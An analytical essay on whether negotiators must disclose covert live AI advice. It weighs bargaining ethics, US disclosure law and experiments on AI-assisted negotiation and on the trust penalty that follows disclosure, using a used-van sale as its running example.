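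Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, agrees that there is no good reason to think negotiators consent to lies, but he defends lies about reservation prices. A reservation price is the lowest price a seller would accept or the highest a buyer would pay. His defence rests on assumption of risk. People assume a risk if they knowingly and voluntarily expose themselves to it and it is fair to impose it on them. His example is Paolo, a puritan who joins a poker game after telling the other players that he does not consent to their lies. They laugh, and he plays anyway. Paolo hasn't consented, but he knows the others will lie, and it would be unfair to make them change the game for him.

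Strudler thinks lies about reservation prices can also be useful. If you reveal your true limit first, the other side can exploit it, so negotiators bluff and let the truth come out slowly. In Madrid, Strudler once asked a taxi driver to move about ten boxes, and the driver said it was impossible. Strudler paid him and gave up, and only then realized that the driver had been opening a negotiation over an unusually high fare. In *Deception and Mutual Trust*, Dees and Cramton (1995) replied to an earlier version of this argument by saying that deception in bargaining is regrettable even when it concerns only a reservation price.

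Strudler's test is more useful for hidden software than Carr's analogy. Anyone selling a van knows that buyers look up prices and ask friends, so the seller assumes the risk of facing a well-advised buyer. It's less clear that the seller knowingly assumes the risk that software is analysing every sentence they say, because many people don't know such products exist. Strudler makes an exception for naive negotiators, who can't assume a risk they don't understand.

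Secret AI assistance may also fail the fairness condition. Strudler defends bluffing partly because it protects both sides equally, by letting each hide its limit from the other. Software that estimates the seller's limit from what they say weakens only the seller's protection. So a defense of bluffing doesn't automatically justify secretly using software to see through it. The balance returns if both sides can get the software and know that the other might have it.

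Richard Shell, who teaches negotiation at the Wharton School, sorts negotiators into three schools. Chameleon Partnership's *Is Bluffing Just Part of the Game* describes the clash between two of them, the Poker School, which it associates with Carr, and the Idealist School. A member of the Poker School would hide the AI adviser wherever the law allowed it. An idealist would refuse to lie about it but might not mention it unasked. The third school, the pragmatists, worry about their reputation. A pragmatist might say nothing to a stranger selling one van but tell a supplier they expect to deal with for ten years, because the supplier may find out and stop trusting them.

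### What the seller loses

Suppose the seller would accept no less than $9,000 for the van, and the buyer would pay up to $10,500. Any price between those limits leaves both better off than no deal, so they have a gain of $1,500 to divide. Without software, they might settle halfway, at $9,750. Now suppose the buyer's software correctly estimates the seller's minimum at about $9,000, and the buyer refuses to pay more than $9,200. The seller gets $550 less, but still $200 more than their minimum.

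Staying silent about an AI adviser differs in an important way from lying about the van itself. A buyer who pays $9,750 for a van with a failing gearbox may be much worse off than if they had walked away, but a seller who knows their own minimum can refuse anything below it, however good the buyer's advice. This assumes that the seller's minimum is sensible and that the buyer doesn't use the software to talk them out of it. If the software suggests persuasive false claims about the van's condition and the buyer repeats them, the buyer is lying with the software's help.

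Here the software has moved $550 from one person to the other without creating any value. If it wrongly estimated the seller's minimum at $8,800 and the buyer refused to go above $8,900, there would be no sale, and the whole $1,500 in value would be lost.

Kronman (1978) makes an economic argument for secrecy in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*. He argues that whether someone who knows the other party is mistaken must speak up or may profit from the mistake depends on how they acquired that knowledge. A mining company that pays for surveys may find copper under a farm. If it had to tell the farmer before buying the land, the farmer would raise the price, the company couldn't recover the cost of its surveys, and it would do fewer of them. Someone who overhears the same news on a bus has spent nothing to get it, so making them disclose it wouldn't discourage anyone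 from looking for copper.

Later writers distinguished productive information, which helps put things to better use, from redistributive information, which only changes who gets the money. *Mistake in Contract* combines the two ideas, arguing that the law should protect deliberately sought information if it is productive but require its disclosure if it is redistributive, since the effort spent finding redistributive information has no overall benefit. There is no economic need to protect information acquired by chance.

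The van buyer has three things they could disclose, and the argument treats each differently.

- The software may recognize that the van has a rare engine that collectors want. This is productive information, because it can help the van reach someone who values it more, so Kronman's argument supports letting the buyer keep it.
- The software's estimate of the seller's minimum is redistributive. The buyer paid for the software, but the payment gives little reason to protect an estimate whose main use is to move money from the seller to the buyer.
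- The buyer could reveal only that software is advising them. The seller would then learn nothing about the engine, so most of the reward for finding it would remain.

Kronman's argument is therefore a good reason not to make buyers disclose their research, but a weak reason to let them hide that they have an adviser. It still has some force there, because a seller who knows about the software may say less or ask for a higher price, which would make the software less valuable to the buyer. But the software is cheap, and a small loss in its value probably wouldn't stop many people from researching prices.

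### Professional and legal tests

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 covers lawyers who negotiate for clients. It doesn't bind an ordinary van buyer, but it shows what a profession that often negotiates considers acceptable. Under Nebraska's version, *§ 3-504.1. Truthfulness in statements to others* (Nebraska Judicial Branch), a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact, and must disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless confidentiality rules prevent it. A material fact is one that would matter to a reasonable person deciding whether, or on what terms, to agree. The official comment adds that a lawyer "generally has no affirmative duty to inform an opposing party of relevant facts."

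The comment adds that, by convention, negotiators don't ordinarily treat estimates of value, or what a party says it would settle for, as statements of material fact. The same goes for the existence of an undisclosed principal, someone for whom another person is secretly bargaining, unless hiding the principal would be fraud. If a lawyer can usually conceal whom they represent, it's hard to see why they should have to reveal who or what advises them. Under this rule, a lawyer buying the van for a client could ordinarily say nothing about live price advice. But the comment also treats half-truths and some omissions as false statements, so a lawyer who said "I'm alone in the house" to hide the software might break the rule.

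American courts apply a broader test to everyone, though the details differ by state. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes the case law in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under section 551, someone who stays silent about a fact in a business deal is liable as if they had denied it, but only if they had a duty to disclose it.

Abrahamson (1980), in *Ollerman v. O'Rourke Co., Inc.*, explained this rule for the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. Roy Ollerman had bought a building plot from a property developer for $12,600. When his builders dug the foundations, they uncapped a hidden well and released water. He said that the developer had known about the well, and that dealing with it had cost him thousands of dollars. The court let his claim proceed, holding that a developer selling a residential plot to a non-commercial buyer must disclose material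 facts that it knows and the buyer can't readily discover.

Traditionally, parties with no special relationship could keep quiet. Abrahamson lists exceptions that courts had made, including active concealment, half-truths, relationships of trust, and facts that only one party could discover. Section 551 also has a catch-all rule, which requires a party to disclose a fact if it is basic to the transaction, the party knows the other is about to agree under a mistake about it, and the other would reasonably expect disclosure because of their relationship, the customs of the trade or other circumstances.

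A basic fact concerns the essence of what the parties are exchanging, while a material fact may only be an important reason to agree. A failing gearbox could well be basic to the sale of a van, but the buyer's software almost certainly isn't, because the seller is exchanging the van for money and gets the agreed price. The software might still be material if sellers would bargain differently once they knew about it, but materiality isn't enough under the catch-all rule.

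*Ollerman* does suggest where a court might go further. The Wisconsin court was concerned about a professional who knew something an amateur couldn't easily discover. A dealer who buys vans from private sellers over video calls, using software to analyse their answers, is more like the developer in that case than a private buyer is. But a court would have to extend the rule considerably to cover the dealer, because the well made the plot less useful for building, whereas the software doesn't change the van.

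A hidden window also raises the question of active concealment. Clark, in *Fraud Is A False Representation Continued*, quotes the United States Supreme Court's remark that "mere silence is quite different from concealment." A buyer who keeps the software on a second monitor is merely silent, but one who shares a screen to show the seller a bank balance, with an answer window on it that only the buyer can see, comes closer to concealment. Even so, concealment usually matters in law when it hides something about the deal that the other person would otherwise have found, and the van seller has no particular right to inspect the buyer's screen.

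Contract law addresses a similar question, but to decide whether the misled party can escape the contract. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts § 161* lists the situations in which non-disclosure counts as an assertion, three of which could matter for AI advice.

- Somebody must speak up to keep an earlier statement from becoming a misrepresentation. If the buyer truthfully says they have no help and then switches the software on, they may have to correct themselves.
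- Somebody must correct a mistake about a basic assumption behind the contract if staying silent would breach good faith and reasonable standards of fair dealing. The seller may assume the buyer is unaided, but that is rarely an assumption on which anyone sells a van.
- Somebody must disclose a fact if a relationship of trust and confidence entitles the other person to know it.

These are American rules. English law is no more demanding. *Culpable Silence* (1998), a Canadian article, quotes the view that English law has been "traditionally hostile to the imposition of duties of disclosure."

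### When the seller asks

If the seller asks, "Is anything helping you with your answers?", the buyer can still refuse to say, but answering no would be a lie. Strudler's defence of bluffing doesn't cover that lie, because the lie isn't about a reservation price. State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* similarly treats a lawyer's stated settlement position as ordinarily acceptable, but not "a specific, verifiable false claim". Whether software is running is a specific fact, even if the seller would struggle to verify it.

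The question may also make the fact material. Under Abrahamson's opinion, a fact is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the party keeping quiet has reason to know that this particular person does. A seller who asks has shown that they care, so the buyer can no longer argue that they didn't know it mattered. A false answer still isn't automatically fraud, since the seller would normally also have to show that they justifiably relied on it and lost money. *Negotiating With Liars*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, recounts Shell's 1991 warning that what moralists call merely unethical in negotiation often turns out to be illegal.

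A duty to answer truthfully is easier to defend than a duty to volunteer the information, but it gives the seller less protection than it seems to. Sherwood describes a simulated sale of a faulty computer hard drive with 148 students, in which 39% lied when asked directly and 25% lied unprompted. In another simulation, 96 MBA students played a manufacturer buying a part that they knew would be obsolete in three years. When the supplier asked how long the contract would last, 2% told the truth, 43% concealed it and 55% lied. These rates may not carry over to actual deals, because students playing roles have no real customers to lose, but they do show that a direct question often fails to get the truth.

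If buyers who aren't using an AI adviser readily say so when asked, refusing to answer reveals that a buyer is using one. Buyers who want to keep their methods private would therefore have to refuse every time, whether or not they had help.

The seller also has to think of the question. In Kim Lane Scheppele's theory of legal secrets, a secret is shallow if the other person suspects there is something to find out, and deep if it never occurs to them that there is. *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law* summarizes her prediction that courts will require disclosure of deep secrets, but of shallow ones only if the parties had very unequal chances of discovering the information. Live AI advice is a deep secret for a seller who has never heard of it. As the products become familiar, the secret becomes shallow and the case for making buyers volunteer the information weakens. People who follow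 technology will know about these products years before some others do.

### The friend on the earpiece

Defenders of silence can point out that people have always taken advice. Someone buying a van might ring a mechanic the night before, or leave a call with the seller for five minutes to ask a friend. Few people would say the buyer had to disclose either conversation. Professional sellers do the same when they go to check a price with a manager. If taking advice without disclosing it were deceptive in itself, much ordinary bargaining would be deceptive too.

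The software most resembles a friend who listens to the whole call and whispers advice through an earpiece. This feels less innocent than consulting a friend in the next room, although the advice might be identical, because the seller thinks only one person is listening. So the comparison with human advisers supports silence about the advice much better than it supports silence about the listening.

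AI could differ from the whispering friend in several ways, though not all of them justify a disclosure duty.

AI help is harder to notice because it is fast. A buyer who keeps leaving the room shows that they are consulting someone, and the seller can take a break too. The three-second wait in the Guangzhou test could look like a pause to think. The seller loses a warning sign they would usually have had, but they never had a right to insist that the buyer's advisers be slow.

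Unequal access to AI can narrow or widen the gap between negotiators. Without AI, a private buyer facing a dealer with twenty years' experience is usually at a disadvantage, which cheap AI advice can reduce. If the dealer has the better software, the gap widens. A rule based only on who had AI would miss this difference, because the weaker party may need it most. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Power of AI to Shape Negotiations* raises the related worry that powerful clients may impose their choice of automated agents on smaller counterparts. Disclosure wouldn't help much there, because the smaller company would already know about the agent and couldn't refuse it.

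A buyer might also use software to read the seller's emotions from their voice or face. Good negotiators do this too, and a seller who sounds desperate can't complain that the buyer noticed. But people control their expressions according to who they think is observing them. If a program could reliably detect anxiety that no person would notice, the seller would be giving away information without knowing there was anything to hide. This argument depends on how accurate such programs are. An inaccurate one may harm the buyer who relies on it more than it harms the seller.

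The clearest difference is that a friend remembers the gist of a call, while software can produce a full transcript, which the company behind it may keep. INSEAD Knowledge notes that negotiators sometimes reveal confidential details informally to build trust or break a deadlock, and that someone could later exploit those details if an automated system captured them. A seller who mentions a divorce to explain why the van must go by Friday may be willing to tell the buyer but not a software company. Some places also require consent to recording, which can force disclosure whatever the ethics of bargaining. But these are reasons to disclose any software that captures the call, even a note-taker, whether or not it gives advice.

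### Should an ordinary buyer have to tell?

The best case for a duty to disclose begins with the seller's ability to protect themselves. Bargaining between strangers is fair because each can decide what to reveal, and the seller can't decide sensibly without knowing that software is using their remarks to estimate their lowest price. Telling them takes one sentence and doesn't reveal the buyer's budget or research. If buyers have to disclose only when asked, the people who lose most will be those who know too little about AI to ask. A buyer who would object to the seller hiding an adviser also has trouble explaining why they should be able to hide their own.

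The best case against calling silence deception is that the seller has no claim to an unaided opponent. Sellers know their own minimum, can take as much advice as they like and can walk away. A duty to disclose only AI advice would be arbitrary, since a buyer getting better advice from a friend on the phone could stay silent. A duty to disclose all advice would cover spouses, mechanics and price guides, and people would soon ignore the disclosures. It would also burden inexperienced buyers, who gain most from the help, but not dealers who already have the same knowledge.

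When the AI advises only on price, the case against a duty to disclose it seems stronger. A buyer who stays silent is keeping a familiar kind of bargaining secret, and the seller still gets the price they agreed to. The case for a duty is better when a business uses the software on a private individual, because the business knows about a risk the individual may never have considered and can easily add a one-sentence disclosure to every call.

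### Fiduciaries, mediators and arbitrators

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a client's agent, doesn't have a stranger's freedom to keep quiet, because they must put the other person's interests first. An agent who wants to buy something from their own client generally has to disclose whatever would reasonably affect the client's judgment. Suppose a financial adviser sells a client an investment while software suggests how to overcome the client's doubts. The client thinks the adviser is on their side, and would surely want to know that a program is coaching the adviser to close the sale. Silence is much closer to deception here than in the van sale, because the client has good reason not to be on guard.

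A mediator helps the parties reach their own agreement and often meets each of them privately. In those meetings, people may reveal the lowest offer they would take, which they hide from each other, because the mediator has promised confidentiality. If software transcribes a private meeting, each party needs to know before speaking who will hold the transcript and whether the software could use it in the other party's session. Software that suggests questions could also bias mediators without their realizing it, if it consistently proposes compromises near one side's position.

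A mediator's presence doesn't necessarily mean the parties owe each other more candour. Ezel's *ABA 2006-04-12* summarizes a 2006 American Bar Association opinion that the stricter duty of candour to a tribunal does not hold lawyers to a higher standard in negotiation. A party's lawyer could therefore keep quiet about live AI advice in a mediation under much the same rule as in any other negotiation, but the mediator should tell everyone about any AI advice they are using themselves.

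An arbitrator decides the dispute, so both sides need to know what might influence the decision and have a chance to respond to it. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines on AI in arbitration leave disclosure of AI use to be decided case by case. But an arbitrator may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' 2025 guideline encourages arbitrators to consult the parties about using AI tools.

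These guidelines fit live assistance reasonably well. The parties lose little if they aren't told about a program that only finds the contract page a witness has just mentioned. But if the program flags during the hearing that the witness seems to be lying, the arbitrator has received an opinion that neither side can cross-examine, and disclosing it after the award can't make that fair.

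## What hidden AI help does to negotiation results

The van example relies on the assumption that the buyer's software moved $550 from the seller to the buyer without creating any value. AI might instead help people find deals that suit both sides better, and a few experiments have begun to measure its effects.

### A bigger gain or a bigger share

The van's seller would accept $9,000 and the buyer would pay $10,500, so the price only determines how they split a gain of $1,500. Other terms can make the gain larger. Suppose the seller is moving house and would gain $300 from keeping the van two more weeks, while the wait would cost the buyer only $50. A later handover adds $250 to the total. Negotiation researchers call increasing the total "value creation" and taking a larger share of it "value claiming." Both terms appear in abstracts that Harvard's Program on Negotiation (2025) published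 from a summit on AI.

People often miss deals like the later handover. Yang and Nyarko (2026) explain in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* that somebody has to reveal what they need before anyone can find such a deal. Both sides share the benefit, but only the person who speaks up takes the risk. For example, a seller who mentions the move sounds like they are in a hurry to sell.

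A hidden adviser that suggests the later handover helps the seller too, but the same program can estimate the seller's minimum price. If the buyer gets the van for $9,200 with a later handover, the total gain rises to $1,750, but the seller gains only $500, compared with $750 in an unaided sale at $9,750. An experiment that measured only the total gain would count this as an improvement, so the unassisted side's gain needs to be measured separately.

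### A trading game with three players

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested hidden AI help on 243 people, recruited online and placed in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours and knew only what the chips were worth to them. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones. The other two privately accepted or declined, and if both accepted, the program picked one at random. The game ended after nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on their gains.

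Every group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help, in random order.

- Advisor: the AI recommends a move and gives a reason, and the player can accept or change it.
- Coach: the player drafts a move, and the AI comments on it before the player submits it.
- Delegate: the AI chooses and makes the move, and the player can't veto it.

All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Everyone in a game had the same kind of help available and decided on each turn whether to use it. The advisor is most like a Cluely window. The delegate goes beyond live AI assistance, because the AI makes the move instead of suggesting it.

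The researchers hid AI use from the other players so that they would respond to the quality of the offers and not to the fact that an AI had helped. Everyone appeared under an animal's name, and nothing on the screen showed whether an offer came from a person or an AI.

A group's score was its total gain divided by the largest gain its chips allowed, and the scores of its three players add up to that number. For comparison, the researchers used 72 groups that had played without AI in an earlier study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025). Those players tended to offer one chip for one chip, which seemed fair but meant they missed better trades. The table gives the estimated averages.

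| Help available | Group score | Score of players who made no offers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| None (earlier study) | 0.537 | 0.179 |
| Advisor | 0.543 | 0.162 |
| Coach | 0.563 | 0.191 |
| Delegate | 0.621 | 0.218 |

Only the delegate raised the group score by much. If the delegate had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time, or 10% after correcting for testing three kinds of help. The comparison also relies on groups that played at a different time, so the evidence for a gain is only suggestive.

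The advisor's result was weak even though its advice was good. In advisor games, accepted trades that began with an AI-assisted offer created about 20% more joint gain than trades people proposed on their own. But players made 45% of their offers without the AI, and they changed 29% of its recommendations, more often to make the trade smaller. The AI also took about 10 seconds of a 60-second turn, which a faster model would reduce. Players still liked the advisor best. For another game, 44% would choose it, compared with 19% for the delegate, and many said they wanted to stay in control.

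### Did the unassisted players lose?

In delegate games, players who made no offers with AI scored 21.6% higher than the earlier groups and slightly higher than the players who used the delegate, who averaged 0.201. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate made better offers, from which everyone could benefit. If so, AI doesn't necessarily help its users by hurting other people.

The evidence for this is weak, however. These players could have used the AI and chose not to, so they may simply have been better bargainers. Advisor games had almost as many accepted AI-assisted trades as delegate games (158 and 160), and the trades were of similar quality, but non-users gained nothing in the advisor games. It's hard to see why good offers would help non-users in one type of game but not the other. The 21.6% difference is also not statistically significant.

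The advisor games are more relevant to a van seller whose buyer has a hidden advisor, but they are inconclusive. Non-users scored about 10% below the earlier groups, with a margin of error from about a third below to about 15% above. The experiment also didn't include anyone who lacked access to AI while the others had it.

Zhu and colleagues warn that the benefits to other players "might completely evaporate" if the AI help were disclosed. They think players trusted good offers because those offers seemed to come from cooperative people. Players who knew about the AI might have turned those offers down or bargained more defensively. The experiment had no game with disclosure, so this is a conjecture. It's also unclear how firmly players believed the others were unaided, since the researchers had just offered each player an AI.

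If the conjecture is right, disclosure could lead everyone to miss some good trades. But without disclosure, people would be accepting those trades partly because they were wrong about who had proposed them.

### Estate agents with a hidden copilot

In *AI Copilots in Real Estate*, Cong, Hui and Zhou (2025) studied hidden help in a market with far more at stake. In 2019, China's largest platform for resale homes gave its estate agents an AI copilot inside their chat app. It recommended homes for buyers and suggested replies the agent could send them, and it suggested price changes and wrote listings for sellers. Clients generally saw only what the agent chose to use. In the city of Jinan, the company randomly chose 34 neighbourhoods to keep the copilot and blocked it in 34 others for about 11 months.

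In neighbourhoods without the copilot, 53% of listed homes sold within three months. The copilot raised that share by about 11 percentage points. It also cut sellers' waiting time by 31% and buyers' search time by 36%, while prices rose by 4.8%. Both buyers and sellers gave their agents higher ratings.

Sellers gained because they sold faster and for more money. Whether buyers gained is less clear. Cong and colleagues argue that the copilot mainly made searching and coordinating easier and didn't just transfer money from buyers to sellers. When they studied its introduction in 18 other cities, they found that buyers viewed fewer homes and more often praised the recommendations. But the help meant for buyers was associated with higher prices, since prices in those cities rose mainly where more buyers used the app.

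The time buyers saved was very unlikely to be worth the increase in price. In the 18 cities, a typical buyer searched for about 13 days and an average home cost about 2.4 million yuan. If the Jinan percentages applied there, a buyer would save about five days and pay about 117,000 yuan more. Buyers would benefit overall only if they also got homes that suited them much better. Their higher ratings can't establish that they benefited, because no buyer knows what they would have paid without the copilot.

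Another difference is that the van buyer's software serves only the buyer, while the agents had a reason to please both sides. They often represented the buyer and the seller in the same sale, and earned commission when it went through.

In *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Deng (2026) registered an experiment much closer to the van sale, in which 100 buyers would contact 2,000 real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. The buyers would bargain unaided with a quarter of the sellers. With the rest, AI would supply either information alone or information and written messages, which the buyer would send unchanged or edit first. The main outcomes are whether the seller lowers the price and by how much. These outcomes are good for detecting value claiming, since a discount on a sale that would have happened anyway is the buyer's gain and the seller's loss. They would miss most value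 creation, such as a more convenient handover.

Harang Ju of MIT designed an experiment that, according to the Program on Negotiation, gives negotiators suggested chat messages as they bargain and measures both the value of the deal and how fair people think it is.

### An AI that both sides use

The clearest evidence that AI can create value comes from an experiment in which both sides knew about the AI. Yang and Nyarko paired people online to negotiate the sale of a web domain. After some pairs reached a deal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. The other pairs kept their original deals.

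Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposals kept the same price in all but two cases and added terms such as a payment date or who would handle the transfer. People in these pairs rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the others. The experiment didn't put a monetary value on the new terms, and some people may have been happier because they liked the interview or the idea of a deal that was good for both sides.

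The timing gave people a reason to be frank. A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide the deadline while negotiating the price, because a seller who knew about it could hold out for more. Once they have agreed on a price, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may want a quick sale too.

A hidden adviser has to work while the price is still being negotiated, using only what the other side happens to reveal. If the van buyer's software works out that the seller is moving house, the buyer could offer a later handover or push for a lower price. The experiment therefore gives good reason to share an AI openly, but little reason to hide one.

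### Is the AI a material fact?

Zhu and colleagues hid the AI because they expected players to react to it, which suggests that many people would bargain differently if they knew about it. But a fact is material only if it would matter to a reasonable person, and some reactions would be unreasonable, such as rejecting a good trade just because an AI proposed it. It would be reasonable to say less about why you need to sell if software is using your answers to estimate your lowest price.

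Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers whose AI agents were weaker than the seller's paid about 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. On a $9,750 van, that is $195, which most sellers would care about. Both sides used AI, so the gap between an AI and an unaided person could be larger or smaller.

Whether AI is material therefore depends on what it does. It probably is if it estimates the seller's minimum, but probably isn't if it only suggests convenient handover dates.

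### Would equal access be fairer?

A seller who is told that the buyer is using AI is still at a disadvantage. If the seller had the same software, they could estimate the buyer's maximum too, and the price might return to about $9,750. Someone who objects to uneven negotiations might reasonably prefer giving the seller the software to requiring a warning, and the cost needn't be a serious obstacle.

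But two people who both have AI may not have equally good AI. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had AI agents trade belongings for 69 of its employees. In two of the four markets it ran in parallel, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is a lot when the average price was about $20.

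The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs, and of 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku, the weaker one. The agents bargained without any human input, so the differences might be smaller for people who only read suggestions. Still, a van seller with a weaker AI model could lose out to a dealer with a better one and think they had bargained on equal terms.

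Some people also don't use AI help when they have it. In the chip game, 28% to 38% of players, depending on the kind of help, never used it to make an offer. Someone who prefers to sell their van in their own words can still object to a buyer's hidden AI adviser, even if they could have bought one themselves.

Equally good software can leave both sides worse off. Suppose the buyer's program recommends paying no more than $9,200 and the seller's recommends accepting no less than $10,300. If both people follow the advice, they lose the sale and the whole $1,500 gain. If they meet halfway, they agree on $9,750, which they might have reached without AI, but they have also paid for two subscriptions. Cong and colleagues also caution that the copilot's effects may change once every agent has one.

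Equal access to AI also does little good without disclosure, because a seller who doesn't know the buyer has an AI adviser has no particular reason to get one. A seller who is told at the start of the call can open their own AI or keep quiet about the move. An online marketplace could also offer both people the same model and tell them so. A dealer could still secretly use better software, and a private seller who can't match it would still need to be told.

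## What happens when the other party is told

A seller who learns that the buyer has an AI adviser may trust the buyer less or hold out for a better price, even if the advice is harmless. People who admit using AI may therefore suffer a disclosure penalty, meaning that they lose trust or credit, or get a worse deal. Most experiments on disclosure find such a penalty, but few involve anything like a live conversation.

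### The loss of trust

*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers and investors. Participants consistently trusted people less if they disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI was involved in marking their work, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements mentioned AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed using it.

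Trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves.

In Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and saw the managing director's letter dismissing a coworker. Half of them also learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without that information and 2.38 with it. The difference is 0.46 standard deviations, which means that about two thirds of the people who didn't know about ChatGPT trusted the director more than the typical person who did. With only 94 participants, the true effect could be nearly twice as large or close to zero, but a replication found the same pattern.

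The penalty isn't universal. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that disclosure had both positive and negative effects in advertising, and that the experiments it reviews all used American, Dutch or British samples. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which disclosure made summaries of research papers seem more trustworthy. Without disclosure, readers speculated about whether AI had written the text. Disclosure may therefore do less harm when the other party already suspects AI.

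### The penalty in money

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) measured what people lose when others think they are AI. The study analysed 2,234 people in the United States who bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Each group played ten rounds. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing, and the points lost value until players made a deal. Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI." In fact every player was human, and nobody knew their own label.

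In groups with both labels, "AI" players earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% (0.44 standard deviations) less than the £0.879 "Human" players earned. The gap began with the opening offers, where "Human" players facing one opponent of each kind offered an average of 3.3 points to the "Human" and 2.4 to the "AI." Players also left "AI" opponents out of deals slightly more often, but worse terms within deals accounted for 71% of the gap.

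Some groups read that the AI players were independent agents. Others read that a person might have delegated their decisions to the AI, which is closer to a buyer with an adviser. The gap was £0.160 for the first groups and £0.148 for the second. This is little evidence that people treat an AI better when it represents somebody, although the results don't quite rule out a modest difference.

If the same 18% applied to the buyer's $750 share of the gain in an unaided van sale, disclosing the software would cost the buyer $135, much less than the $550 the software gained them in the earlier example. But a seller who knew about the software would probably also reveal less, which would reduce that $550 gain. The 18% may not apply to the van sale, because the game had no talking and a van buyer who reads suggestions still makes the decisions.

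Much of the penalty seems to come from having the "AI" label when others in the group don't. All-"AI" groups earned £0.768 per player, only about 5% less than the £0.805 in all-"Human" groups. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in writing, the "Replicant Effect," where trust falls when people believe that only some of the texts around them come from AI. Cluely's founders may therefore be partly right that the stigma will fade as everyone uses AI. Within the game, though, ten rounds with the same partners did little to reduce the gap.

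### Why people think less of the speaker

One explanation is that AI-assisted words reveal less about the person who sends them. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 399 people in two studies. Participants imagined having planned a neighbourhood fair with a friend, John, and then read a text message from him. For some participants, the message carried the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI."

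In the first study, 119 people rated how likely a warm person, and then a cold person, would be to communicate as John did. Both ratings ran from 1 to 9. The researchers combined them into a score:

score for warmth = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating).

A score of 0.5 means the message gives no indication of whether John is warm or cold. The score for an apology fell from 0.75 without the label to 0.50 with it. The score for a message blaming the participant rose from 0.39 to 0.50, though the rise could easily be chance.

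The second study asked 280 other people to rate John's warmth from 1 to 7.

| Message from John | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The drops for thanks and apologies are large, about 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations. The small rises for bragging and blame could easily be due to chance. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label weakens whatever the message would otherwise suggest about John's character. If people simply disliked anyone who used AI, he should have seemed colder in all four cases.

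John's average competence rating also fell, from 4.70 to 4.09, and the drop didn't differ reliably between messages. When asked why John had used AI, people most often said he needed help finding the words. Few attributed it to bad character. An interviewer who learns that a candidate used AI may likewise think the candidate is honest but doubt their ability.

People also value effort. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Rae in which readers trusted a text's quality about equally whether or not its creator had used AI, but considered the AI users less qualified and less hard-working. Some participants in Schilke and Reimann's 2026 research described a hiring manager who used ChatGPT to screen applicants as lazy or "taking the easy route."

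Interviews in Pakistan suggest that this concern isn't only American. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) found in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* that several government-school teachers wouldn't let AI mark quizzes, even with an answer key, because students looked for signs of the teacher's effort. People also took disclosure as a sign of whether the teacher had checked the work. In a live conversation, the speaker has only seconds to check an answer before saying it, so the other party has more reason to wonder whether it was checked.

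AI also makes it less clear who is responsible for what someone says. Khadpe and colleagues discuss earlier research on AI as a "moral crumple zone," named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a conversation went badly, people who knew AI had helped write the messages blamed the sender less. Disclosure can therefore benefit the speaker. A buyer who makes an insulting offer may give less offence by saying the software suggested it. The same excuse would be troubling if the buyer had repeated a false claim about the van, because the buyer chose to say it.

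### Actual help and suspected help

Earlier research had shown that AI can improve a conversation, while the suspicion of AI harms it. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 219 pairs discussed a policy issue by text chat. The researchers randomly gave some people "smart replies," short responses that Google's software suggested. Nobody could see whether their partner had them, so the researchers could separate the effect of using smart replies from the effect of seeming to use them.

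People whose partners used more smart replies rated those partners as more cooperative and felt closer to them. But the more people *believed* their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative the partner seemed. These beliefs correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22), so some people seem to have been judged less cooperative for using smart replies when they hadn't.

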